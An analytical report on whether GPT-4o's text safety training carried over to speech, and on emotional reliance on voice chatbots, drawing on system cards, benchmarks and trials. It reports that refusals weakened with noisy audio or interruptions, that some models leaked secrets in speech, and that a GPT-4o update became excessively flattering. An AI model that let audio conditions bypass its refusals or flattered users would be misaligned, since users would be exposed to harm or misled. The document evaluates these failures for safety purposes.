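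## Whether text safety training carried over to speech

OpenAI reported "strong text-audio transfer for refusals" in 2024. Text-to-audio transfer is the extent to which safety behaviour learned on text also holds when a model takes in and produces speech. OpenAI had to write new rules for questions about a speaker's voice, but it had already trained GPT-4o to follow rules in writing for most other harmful requests, such as one for help with a crime. When transfer is good, a developer can add speech to a model without redoing most of its earlier safety work.

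### How a written test became a spoken one

OpenAI already had large collections of written test prompts. It used Voice Engine to read each prompt aloud, played the recording to GPT-4o, and scored a transcript of the model's spoken answer with the same rule-based classifier it used for written answers.

The test produces two main scores. "Not unsafe" is the share of answers that contain nothing harmful, and "not over-refuse" is the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't turn down. Both are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

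Some written prompts are unsuitable for reading aloud. In two recordings OpenAI published as examples, a question about how much more light a telescope gathers than the pupil of an eye works well as speech, but an algebra problem full of nested brackets is very hard to follow. OpenAI left out or rewrote prompts like the algebra problem, and it warned that the speech synthesiser could have caused some errors in its results. In a safety test, such errors could also make the model look safer than it is. If the synthesiser garbles the word that makes a request dangerous, GPT-4o may give a harmless answer only because it received a different request.

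The synthetic speech was fluent and clean, as in OpenAI's accent tests, whereas a real user may be crying, mumbling or hard to hear over other voices.

Scoring the transcript creates another blind spot, which a simple formula shows:

score = classifier(transcript(recording))

The classifier scores only the transcript, so two recordings with the same words get the same score. If GPT-4o said "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" four times, once in its preset voice, once in a copy of the user's voice, once in a sneering tone and once with a gunshot in the background, the classifier would pass all four as safe refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that transcripts can miss sound effects and unexpected voices.

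Scoring transcripts is sensible for OpenAI's main question, though. The harm in instructions for a crime comes from the words, and GPT-4o's tone of voice makes little difference.

### Two published sets of scores

The web page and the preprint of the system card give different results for this test.

| Score | Web page, text | Web page, speech | Preprint, text | Preprint, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
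| Not unsafe | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not over-refuse | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

According to the web page, about 1% of the written answers and almost none of the spoken ones were unsafe. In the preprint's main table, 5% of the written answers and 7% of the spoken ones were unsafe, but the full table in its appendix repeats the web page's figures. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy anywhere in the document. A footnote to the preprint's over-refusal score mentions conversations being disconnected unnecessarily, which doesn't account for the different numbers. Anyone who quotes one of these scores should say which version it comes from.

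Both versions support the claim of strong transfer, since text and speech scores are never more than two points apart. They differ on whether speech was slightly safer or slightly less safe than text. They differ much more on how safe the model was overall, which matters more to a user than the gap between text and speech.

The appendix breaks the first score down for the most serious kinds of content. It also includes scores for the text model then in general use, so readers can see whether the new voice model had become less safe in writing.

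| Share of answers that were not unsafe | Earlier GPT-4o, text | Voice model, text | Voice model, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Illegal sexual content | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Extremist propaganda | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

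Speech did at least as well as text in every row. But all the models got perfect scores in three of the rows, which suggests that the prompts were too easy to reveal small differences. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts it used.

Equal averages can also hide differences on individual prompts. If a model fails 10 of 1,000 prompts in writing and 10 in speech, both scores are 0.99, but the failures could be the same 10 prompts or 20 different ones. In the second case, switching to speech changed the model's behaviour on 20 prompts, and fixing the written failures may not fix the spoken ones. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to report how often the written and spoken answers to the same prompt agreed.

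A good score in speech also doesn't prove that the safety came from text training. OpenAI concludes that its work on harmful text "successfully carried over to audio output". This is plausible because the same network processes text and audio, so training that changes its response to a written request can also change its response to the spoken version. But OpenAI also post-trained GPT-4o on audio and taught it to refuse some requests about voices. If the audio training included refusals of other harmful requests, some of the success came from that training rather than from text. Testing a version of the model without any refusal training in audio would show how much carried over from text.

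The second safeguard, OpenAI's moderation of transcripts, carried over to speech more simply. The filter processes only text, so it can block severe content in a spoken conversation as it can in a written one.

### Noise, erotic speech and singing

The scores come from clean recordings, but OpenAI mentions anecdotal evidence that refusals weakened when the audio was noisy, echoing or otherwise poor, and when the speaker interrupted an answer, intentionally or not.

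OpenAI gives no numbers, so the effect could be large or barely noticeable, and it doesn't suggest a cause. Perhaps GPT-4o learned to refuse mainly from clear requests and is slower to recognise a harmful one when part of it is inaudible. OpenAI could have measured the effect of noise fairly easily by adding the same noise to its converted prompts and scoring the answers again, but it reports no such test. These anecdotes don't contradict the score of 1.0, because the scored test didn't include those conditions.

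OpenAI restricted erotic and violent content more strictly in speech than in text because it thought such content might be "more evocative or harmful" when spoken. A model whose text safety training carried over perfectly would have broken this rule, because it would have said aloud everything it was allowed to write.

OpenAI ran its existing moderation model on a transcript of the user's request and blocked the answer if the request was for erotic or violent content. This works for explicit requests, but it is less suited to an innocent request that the model answers in an erotic tone, because neither the request nor the transcript of the answer would show anything unusual.

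In a footnote on the web page that is missing from the preprint, OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't design these measures for nonverbal sounds such as an erotic moan, a violent scream or gunshots. It adds that there is "some evidence" that GPT-4o tends to refuse requests for sound effects. A scream has no words, so a transcript may omit it or show it as a harmless "ah". Written chat has no real equivalent, since a chatbot can only describe a scream in writing.

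Music raised a similar difficulty with copyright. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and it extended this training to audio. It also adapted some text filters for spoken conversations, and such filters can in principle catch a song's lyrics. Because a hummed tune has no lyrics, OpenAI also built filters to detect music in the audio itself. For the first limited release, it instructed the model not to sing at all.

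OpenAI said it would track and refine the music filters but published no results for them, and some background music was still getting through in 2025. Banning singing was a blunt solution but may have been sensible while the filters were unproven, because it only stopped users from getting songs.

### Whether a voice persuades better than text

Red teamers worried that falsehoods would be more convincing in speech, especially if users told the model to sound emotional. Transcripts couldn't show whether this was true, so OpenAI had to measure the effect on listeners.

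OpenAI ran a study with more than 3,800 people in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe for one party, presumably to avoid influencing a close election. Some participants listened to a recorded political message from GPT-4o or a human, and others talked with one or the other. OpenAI then measured how far their preferences between hypothetical parties had shifted, and measured this again a week later.

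| Format | GPT-4o, at once | Human, at once | GPT-4o's effect as a share of the human's | GPT-4o, a week later | Human, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% | −0.72% | 1.19% |
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% | 0.82% | 1.78% |

GPT-4o was less persuasive than a human in both formats. Human speakers were more persuasive in conversation than in a recording, while GPT-4o was slightly less so. All of the effects had mostly faded after a week. OpenAI showed participants material with the opposing view only after they had completed the second survey, so that can't be why the effects faded.

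OpenAI used thresholds it had set in advance to rate GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and barely medium for text. These ratings do not show that the model was less persuasive when it spoke, because the voice and text studies measured different opinions and used different human competitors. In the text study, participants read articles or talked to a chatbot about political topics such as abortion, and OpenAI compared GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o did no better than the writers overall but beat them in three of twelve comparisons.

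Neither study presented the same message as both text and speech, so the red teamers' question remained unanswered. Answering it would require one group to read a text and another to hear GPT-4o speak it, preferably with a third group hearing an emotional delivery. The results also apply only to a model from 2024, and newer models may be more persuasive.

### The same requests in text and speech

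Since 2025, researchers outside OpenAI have given other models the same requests in text and in speech. Text safety training carried over to speech well in some of these models and poorly in others.

In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), Feng, Liu and colleagues turned 520 harmful written requests into 8,320 spoken versions, using a neutral voice and five emotions at three intensities each. At least three people checked every recording. The researchers gave the written and spoken requests to ten models, not including GPT-4o, which they used to judge whether each answer followed the request and contained something harmful.

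Six of the ten models gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of the written requests, and all six stayed below 5% in speech, averaged over the emotions. The other four gave harmful answers much more often in text. SALMONN 13B's rate rose from 48.5% in text to 73.6% in speech and Typhoon-audio's from 45.2% to 68.2%, while SpeechGPT's fell from 19.0% to 15.1%. A model with weak refusals in text therefore seems more likely to get much worse in speech, though ten models are too few to be sure.

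Counting only refusals can greatly overstate how much safety a model loses in speech. Feng and colleagues also searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. The share of requests that SALMONN 7B failed to refuse by this measure rose by 67 percentage points in speech, but the share of harmful answers rose by only 4.5 points. Most of the additional answers must have been harmless, perhaps because the model misunderstood the request or replied with something useless.

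The speaker's emotion also affected the results, but the emotion that drew the most harmful answers wasn't the same for every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers 3.4% of the time on average, and the rate varied by about 2 percentage points between emotions. OpenAI's text prompts, converted to speech, wouldn't reveal such variation if Voice Engine read them all in much the same tone.

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports small differences in toxicity between a model's answers to text and audio versions of the same prompt. Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to be more toxic in response to audio, and Qwen2 in response to text, so speech doesn't seem to consistently make models less safe.

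*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison and tests refusals separately from privacy and fairness. Refusals of openly harmful requests carried over to speech with little loss. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech (92.1%) than in written English (82.5%). GPT-4o's audio model refused more than 91% of the time, but it didn't accept text-only input, so there is no text result to compare. Deliberate attacks sharply reduced refusals in both text and speech.

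The results were different for keeping secrets. In one task, the request contained a credential, such as an account number, and the user asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it. In another, the secret was personal information, such as a medical condition, and the user might ask the model to write a post that revealed it. The table shows how often several models leaked each kind of secret.

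| Model | Credentials, text | Credentials, clear speech | Personal secrets, text | Personal secrets, clear speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9% | 77.7% | 8.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 89.8% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6% | 69.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8% | 62.9% | 25.1% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o audio | not tested | 60.9% | not tested | 14.7% |

The two Gemini models were far worse at protecting secrets in speech than in text, even though their refusals of harmful requests had carried over. So one safety behaviour carrying over well is weak evidence that another will. Kimi-Audio did slightly better in speech than in text on both tasks, so the problem isn't universal.

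These leaks may not all count as failures. Wang and colleagues expect the model never to restate a credential, but somebody who dictates an account number may well want to hear it read back. The rule makes more sense when other people are in the room. The rule may help explain why GPT-4o did so much worse here than with the social security numbers in *AudioTrust*.

*VoxSafeBench* also includes requests that are harmless as text but risky given what can be heard in the audio. In one example, a child asks how to drill holes in a wall with a power drill. Answering would be reasonable for an adult, but a child should be told to ask a grown-up. GPT-4o's audio model answered directly every time. It also answered directly in 97.5% of cases where an adult asked about something unsuitable for children while a child was audible in the background, and in 94.9% of cases where someone with slurred speech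 made a request such as how to start a car and drive off.

Human listeners recognised the child's voice in 98.5% of the clips they checked, so the situations weren't too subtle. Wang and colleagues had also reminded every model that the speaker and the background might matter. When they wrote "The speaker is a child" beside the transcript, the best text model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. Models can often respond safely when the situation is described in text but fail to do so when they have to recognise it from audio.

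GPT-4o's training to be cautious about judging speakers by their voices may have made it harder for the model to treat children differently, since that requires judging a speaker's age. OpenAI could let the model silently use a speaker's apparent age to choose a safer answer, while still refusing to state a guess. But adults with high voices would then sometimes get an answer meant for a child without being told why.

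OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's medical knowledge only in text, where the model answered 89.4% of one set of examination questions correctly, and said further work was needed to establish whether such results carried over to audio. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026) tested a later OpenAI speech model, gpt-realtime, on 500 questions from the same collection. The model scored 3.4 percentage points lower with audio than with text, which is about 17 more wrong answers, and 5.1 points lower when the spoken question began with a remark such as "I'm really scared about this". The gap is modest, but it is a safety problem if people rely on the answers, and a test of refusals wouldn't detect it.

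Kim and colleagues also ran 38 scripted conversations about mental health in which the model replied either in speech or in text. At the end of each, the user asked for something the model should decline, such as acting as their therapist. The model agreed at nearly the same rate in both formats, in 58% of the spoken conversations and 63% of the written ones, a difference of two scripts.

However, the final answers were about 4.5 seconds shorter than those in the first three turns, and the voice was faster, lower-pitched and quieter. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the voice becoming less warm just when the user asks for closeness, which a transcript wouldn't show. But the model was answering a different kind of question, and people also speak differently when discussing a personal request than when giving information. The measurements show that delivery can change within a conversation,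 but not that this change did any harm.

Such findings are one reason to give automated safety judges the audio as well as the transcript. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) benchmarks such judges on spoken dialogues, using the audio, the transcript or both.

### GPT-Live and deliberately hard prompts

OpenAI returned to the subject in July 2026 with new, harder tests for GPT-Live. It compared the new models with the GPT-4o-era models behind Advanced Voice Mode, so the results also show how well the older approach performed on these tests.

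One set of prompts came from real conversations that users agreed to share. OpenAI removed personal details and focused on cases that older models did not yet handle ideally. It generated the other set from its own safety policies, focusing on difficult or rare situations, and converted those prompts to speech. The table shows scores for two kinds of content, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Content and test set | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
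|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour, real conversations | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Illicit behaviour, synthetic prompts | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm, real conversations | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Self-harm, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

OpenAI chose the prompts because they were hard, and it warns that neither set reflects how often the models fail in everyday use. The score of 0.63 therefore doesn't mean that Advanced Voice Mode mishandled more than a third of the dangerous requests it received. For the same reason, the gap between these figures and the near-perfect ones from 2024 isn't evidence that the older models had become less safe.

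The selection of prompts also affects the comparison between the older and newer models. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of all requests, but on different ones. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first would fail every prompt and the second almost none, although they are equally safe overall. OpenAI's selection can't have been that extreme, since the older models passed most of the prompts drawn from real conversations. Still, some of GPT-Live's advantage on those prompts probably comes from how OpenAI picked them. Its advantage on the synthetic prompts is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI aimed those at weak areas rather than at particular failures.

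Some of the improvement may also come from outside the speech model. OpenAI tested GPT-Live with delegation switched on, so it could pass difficult requests to a separate text model with its own safety training. This is a fair test of the product people use, but if the text model handled many of the dangerous requests, the improvement would be due to that model rather than to safety training transferring better to speech.

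Neither set includes scores for the same prompts in writing, so OpenAI can't calculate a gap between text and speech from them. The prompts from real conversations may not have tested listening at all. OpenAI says it transcribed the users' audio and then generated the model's response, which suggests that the models received the words but not the original sound. The synthetic prompts are the only ones for which it clearly says it used audio as input. If the models did receive only the words from real conversations, those requests had lost their noise, hesitation and emotion, and the only requests tested with sound were in artificial speech.

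The 2024 filter only blocked the output, whereas the system around GPT-Live checks the conversation as it happens and can steer the answer, interrupt it with a spoken safety message, show sources of support on the screen or end the call. OpenAI adopted some of these measures specifically for voice. A pause to check an answer is more noticeable in live speech than in text, and the user may already have heard part of a harmful sentence when the software stops it.

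OpenAI considers its two test sets complementary. It thinks the strong results on synthetic prompts show that safety training is carrying over for clear, deliberately constructed risks, but cautions that they may not predict behaviour in real use. Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. The failures OpenAI found in real conversations were often subtler and less severe. On self-harm, GPT-Live-1 beat its predecessor by 7 points on prompts from real conversations, compared with 26 points on synthetic prompts.

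## Emotional reliance on a humanlike voice

Emotional reliance develops over weeks, so it can't be tested one answer at a time the way refusals can. Much of the harm would also occur outside the conversation, for example when somebody sleeps less or stops calling a friend. OpenAI had very little evidence about such reliance when it released GPT-4o's speech mode.

During early testing, OpenAI noticed red teamers and internal users using language that might indicate a connection with the model. The only example it gives is "This is our last day together." This is ambiguous, because red teamers had access for a limited time and one of them may simply have been pointing out that the testing was about to end. People also say similar things to objects, such as a car they are about to sell.

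OpenAI wrote that these cases "appear benign" but called for more research into how the effects might develop over longer periods. It didn't count the cases or compare them with typed conversations. It promised to study emotional reliance further but described no safeguard specific to it.

### From a humanlike voice to dependence

GPT-4o's voice makes talking to it more like talking to a person, so OpenAI was concerned that users may be more inclined to anthropomorphize it, meaning to attribute human behaviour and characteristics to it. OpenAI expected that users might then trust the model too much, including when it states something false. They might also form a social relationship with it and feel less need for human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships.

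Memory and tools could deepen the dependence. A model that completes tasks and later brings up details about the user is a better product, but it is also harder to give up for the same reasons. OpenAI also worried that long use might change what people consider normal, since GPT-4o lets users interrupt at any time, which would be rude between people.

Any step in this path can fail while the others hold. Somebody can thank a chatbot without believing what it says, or depend on it every day for spreadsheets without feeling any affection for it. Only the first step depends on the voice, since memory and tools work just as well in typed conversations. Even the research on attachment that OpenAI cites is a study of Replika, a companion app that began as a text chatbot.

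### Attachment to chatbots that only type

People were already confiding in a text program in the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, which followed simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, as a psychotherapist might. It had no voice and did not understand what users typed. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few messages with it.

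Replika's users have formed much longer attachments. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who depended on Replika often saw it as having needs and emotions that they had to look after. The research linked this to harm to their mental health. This strong form of anthropomorphization didn't require speech.

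GPT-4o itself became another example in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's choice of models. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Advanced Voice Mode still ran on a GPT-4o-era model, so the protesters had mainly lost the text version, and they missed its personality and way of writing.

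Text is therefore enough to produce strong attachment. Speech could still make attachment more common or more intense, but finding out requires comparing similar users, some of whom type and some of whom talk.

### Four weeks of typing or talking

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran such a comparison as a randomized trial. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The final analysis covers the 981 who completed the study. Their average age was about 40, and roughly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

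Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of GPT-4o:

- The text version had ChatGPT's default personality.
- The neutral voice was Advanced Voice Mode with instructions to be professional and emotionally distant.
- The engaging voice was the same mode with instructions to be warmer and more expressive.

They also assigned each participant one of three kinds of conversation. Some got a personal subject each day, such as a treasured memory, some got an impersonal one, such as budgeting, and the rest chose their own. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

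The trial used questionnaires to measure four outcomes. The loneliness scale includes statements such as "I lack companionship." The socialization scale measures how many relatives and friends a person has recently been in touch with or could call on for help. Emotional dependence covers feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at losing it. Problematic use covers signs of compulsion, such as lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down.

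Fang and colleagues then fitted an equation to the final scores:

final score = constant + b × initial score + v × voice + d × daily use + adjustments for age, gender and type of conversation

v is the difference in score between a voice version and text for people who started with the same score and used the chatbot for the same amount of time. The last column of the table gives d, the difference in score associated with one standard deviation more daily use. All figures are in points on the questionnaire's own scale.

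| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | One standard deviation more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.040 | −0.034 | +0.034 |
| Socialization (0–5) | +0.012 | +0.030 | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.074 | −0.114 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.029 | −0.041 | +0.040 |

The voices did better than text on every outcome, the opposite of what OpenAI had feared, but the differences are tiny. The largest, 0.114 points of emotional dependence, is about a sixth of the standard deviation among participants after the first week. The differences in loneliness are about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The average dependence score after a week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants weren't dependent.

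### How firm the advantage of voice is

Fang and colleagues report that the voices' advantages in loneliness, dependence and problematic use are statistically significant. But when they analysed the weekly questionnaires with a second model, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person, none of the differences between voice and text was significant.

The disagreement may come from repeated rows in the first analysis. Its published table lists 981 observations, but the 4,896 residual degrees of freedom fit a dataset of 4,905 rows, or five for each participant. If the analysis counted each participant as five separate people, its standard errors are too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

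The standard error for dependence with the engaging voice would grow from 0.020 to about 0.045. The difference of 0.114 would still be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is fairly good evidence that the engaging voice was associated with less dependence than text. The difference in loneliness with the neutral voice would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance.

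The comparison at equal time also leaves out one way in which a voice could do harm. Participants spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. If a pleasant voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, the extra time is part of the voice's effect:

total effect of voice = effect at equal time + extra time × effect of time

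Fang and colleagues don't publish the standard deviation of daily use. If it were three minutes, the engaging voice's extra 1.81 minutes would be 0.6 standard deviations. Multiplying that by 0.106 gives 0.064 points of added dependence, which would cancel more than half of the 0.114-point advantage. This assumes that longer use causes dependence, which the trial didn't establish, and typing time was an estimate.

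Fang and colleagues also found that the neutral voice lost its advantage among heavier users. In their equation for problematic use, the neutral voice scores 0.027 points below text at average use, but its score rises relative to text by 0.028 points for each standard deviation of extra use. The two are level about one standard deviation above average use, and beyond that the neutral voice is worse. The engaging voice didn't show this pattern. The standard errors for this result are as small as those in the first table, so the same doubt applies.

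### Heavy use and the missing comparison group

In both analyses, longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less socializing. This is the trial's most consistent result, but the size of the association is less certain. The increase in dependence was 0.106 points in the first analysis and 0.03 in the second.

The direction of causation is uncertain too, because Fang and colleagues assigned people to text or voice at random but let them decide how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. A bad second week might have led somebody to talk to ChatGPT more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which describes the trial alongside a study of ordinary ChatGPT use, reports that people who socialized less at the start tended to use the chatbot more, though the correlation was very weak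 (−0.09). The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was −0.217, so time spent accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change (r² = 0.047).

Very few participants were heavy users. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day and the maximum was 27.65 minutes, so someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night is well outside the range of this trial.

Across all groups, loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week, and so did socialization. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial can compare ways of using ChatGPT but can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

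About 61% of the people who enrolled are missing from the results. Some stopped taking part, and Fang and colleagues excluded others who skipped tasks or used the wrong version. If people who disliked the voice dropped out more often than people who disliked text, the voice groups' results would look better than they should. It is mildly reassuring that the final groups were similar in size, each with at least 99 people.

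Phang and colleagues add that the study's design may have weakened attachment. Participants got a voice they hadn't chosen, many had to discuss subjects they might not care about, and all received $100 for finishing, whereas real attachments are usually voluntary. Four weeks may also be too short for attachment to form.

The trial first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, because the questions make little sense to somebody who hasn't used the chatbot. The starting scores therefore already include any difference that appeared during that week. If the novelty of a talking machine matters most at the beginning, the trial would have missed part of its effect.

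### Three million conversations

Phang and colleagues also examined how people used ChatGPT without instructions. To protect privacy, they had a language model, rather than a person, check conversations for emotional cues. It applied 25 tests, including five broad ones for themes such as loneliness or possible dependence, and narrower ones for particular behaviour, such as a user expressing affection or the model using a pet name.

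In a first sample of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most of the cues appeared between 3 and 10 times as often in speech as in text. The trial in the same research gives good reason to doubt that this difference strongly supports OpenAI's concern. People in the trial couldn't choose between speaking and typing, and the voice groups didn't show clearly more emotional cues. The text version of the model produced more of them than either voice did.

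Phang and colleagues think that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose speech. This could make spoken conversations emotional far more often than typed ones, even if speaking doesn't change anyone's behaviour. As an invented example, suppose 5% of all conversations are emotional, and people use speech for half of those but for only 10% of the rest. About 21% of spoken conversations would then be emotional, compared with 3% of typed ones, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

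ChatGPT still offered its older voice mode, the chain of three models, at the time. Emotional cues were slightly more common there than in Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues suggest this was because users hadn't yet got used to the newer mode. People were therefore having emotional conversations with a system whose main model received text, not audio. This counts against the idea that speech-to-speech models created the problem, though hearing a voice reply may still matter.

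For the main analysis, Phang and colleagues followed heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, defined as anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of messages on at least one day, and compared them with randomly chosen users of the mode. They analysed more than 3 million conversations in all. Every cue was more common among the heavy users, and some were more than twice as common.

Even among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most of the tests for emotional cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users. For a small number of people they appeared in more than half of all conversations, but an average over all users would hide these people almost completely.

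Emotional cues mostly held steady or declined over three months. They increased in a small group of users, but Phang and colleagues knew too little about these users to tell whether the model or something else in their lives was responsible. A person going through a divorce, for example, might well talk to ChatGPT differently for a while.

Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a survey, 2,333 from ordinary users of the voice mode and 1,743 from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group called it a friend or preferred it to face-to-face conversation. Those who called it a friend had more emotional conversations, which is some evidence that the automated tests detect something real.

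The survey was optional and appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only in the phone app. People who talked to ChatGPT only on a phone would not have seen the survey. The automated tests used only transcripts, so they missed any emotion that was in the voice but not in the words.

### Voice, personality, flattery and memory

The trial's text version used ChatGPT's default personality, but neither voice version did. A difference between the text and neutral voice groups could come from hearing a voice, from the neutral voice's instructions to be distant, or from both. A fourth group using a voice with the default personality would have separated these two effects.

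The comparison between the two voices is cleaner because only their instructions differed. The engaging voice showed more warmth, but users didn't consistently respond with more emotion. They shared more information and thoughts with it than with the neutral voice, though not more feelings. People who could choose their subject made more small talk with the engaging voice. Phang and colleagues report that the engaging voice with free choice of subject was the most common condition among the top tenth of participants by time. The voice's personality may therefore affect how long people use it more than how they talk to it.

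Participants disclosed more about themselves in text than in speech. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, particularly in public places, and that text users can imagine whatever voice and character they like, while speech users get the ones the company supplies. The second explanation reverses OpenAI's reasoning from 2024, since an imagined companion may suit a person better than an audible one. The trial doesn't directly support either explanation, and it didn't record where people were when they used ChatGPT.

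Near the end of the study, participants also described how they saw the chatbot. Fang and colleagues found no significant connection between seeing it as human and any of the four outcomes, although OpenAI's path implies that people who found it more human should have become more dependent. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it, by 0.13 points for each step on the trust scale, as were those who saw it more as a friend, by 0.04 points. These results support the link between trust and dependence in OpenAI's path better than its starting point, seeing the chatbot as human. But participants answered these questions after weeks of use, so dependence could have produced the trust.

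The gender of the voice may matter more than whether people use voice or text. ChatGPT spoke in either Ember, which resembles a man's voice, or Sol, which resembles a woman's, and participants couldn't choose. Fang and colleagues report that a voice of the opposite gender was associated with 0.17 points more loneliness and 0.16 points more dependence, larger differences than any between voice and text. However, their table labels the result as applying to women who heard a male voice. The result also needs a separate test because it comes from an analysis of dozens of characteristics, where a few striking results are likely to appear by chance.

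Flattery could produce attachment in text or voice, since being agreed with is pleasant in both. Earlier research cited by Fang and colleagues found that chatbots tend to repeat users' beliefs back to them, even false ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the complaints were largely about its written replies. The trial didn't vary flattery, so it can't show how much flattery contributes to attachment or whether spoken flattery is more effective.

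The trial also can't isolate the effect of memory, because ChatGPT's memory was on in every group. Phang and colleagues would like a future study to require some participants to personalize the chatbot and forbid others from doing so. In the usage data, heavy users who had written custom instructions, telling ChatGPT about themselves or how to respond, had emotional cues in about the same share of conversations as those who hadn't. This is weak evidence about the effect of personalization, because people choose whether to write such instructions, and the comparison doesn't cover ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

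Of these factors, time spent is the best predictor of emotional use but the hardest to interpret, because a chatbot can hold someone's attention by being useful as well as by being warm, flattering or well informed about their life. Fang and colleagues found that among heavier users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than conversations on topics the users chose freely. Some of what the questionnaire measures as emotional dependence may be closer to practical reliance, such as feeling no longer able to plan a week without help.

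### How many people rely on ChatGPT

In an October 2025 account of how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, and that these signs appeared in about 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

The estimate doesn't separate speech from text, so it can't show whether talking makes attachment more common. It is also very sensitive to detection errors. If the method wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users, two-thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The method could also miss many real cases, because someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours every evening may never say anything that sounds like attachment.

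A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people are affected every week. A million people who each have one lonely evening are a much smaller problem than a million who have withdrawn from their friends. OpenAI's estimate does fit the pattern in the usage study, where most of the concern involves a very small share of a very large number of users.

### GPT-Live's conflicting scores

By 2026 OpenAI was scoring its voice models on emotional reliance, which it hadn't done for GPT-4o's release. It used two sets of deliberately hard prompts, which also tested for other kinds of harm. The new GPT-Live models did no better than their predecessors on one set and much better on the other.

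| Test set | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real conversations | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Emotional reliance was the only category in which GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor on prompts from real conversations. OpenAI says the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of prompts, and a small test can miss a real decline. If each reply either passed or failed and the two sets of results were independent, a drop of this size would be significant with about 270 prompts, so there were probably fewer. With 100 prompts, the data would be compatible with anything from a drop of 0.16 to a gain of 0.04. The result is still a little worrying, because the way OpenAI selected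 these prompts should have favoured the newer models.

Results on the two sets can differ because the danger is likely to be explicit in a synthetic prompt but can be much harder to see in a real conversation. In a synthetic prompt, a user might say she has stopped seeing her friends because ChatGPT is better company, and a well-trained model should recognise this and encourage her to see them. In a real conversation, a man who describes his day to ChatGPT every evening may never say anything alarming, and whether a warm reply is kind or harmful depends on the rest of his life. A model could learn to handle the first case very well without getting better at the second.

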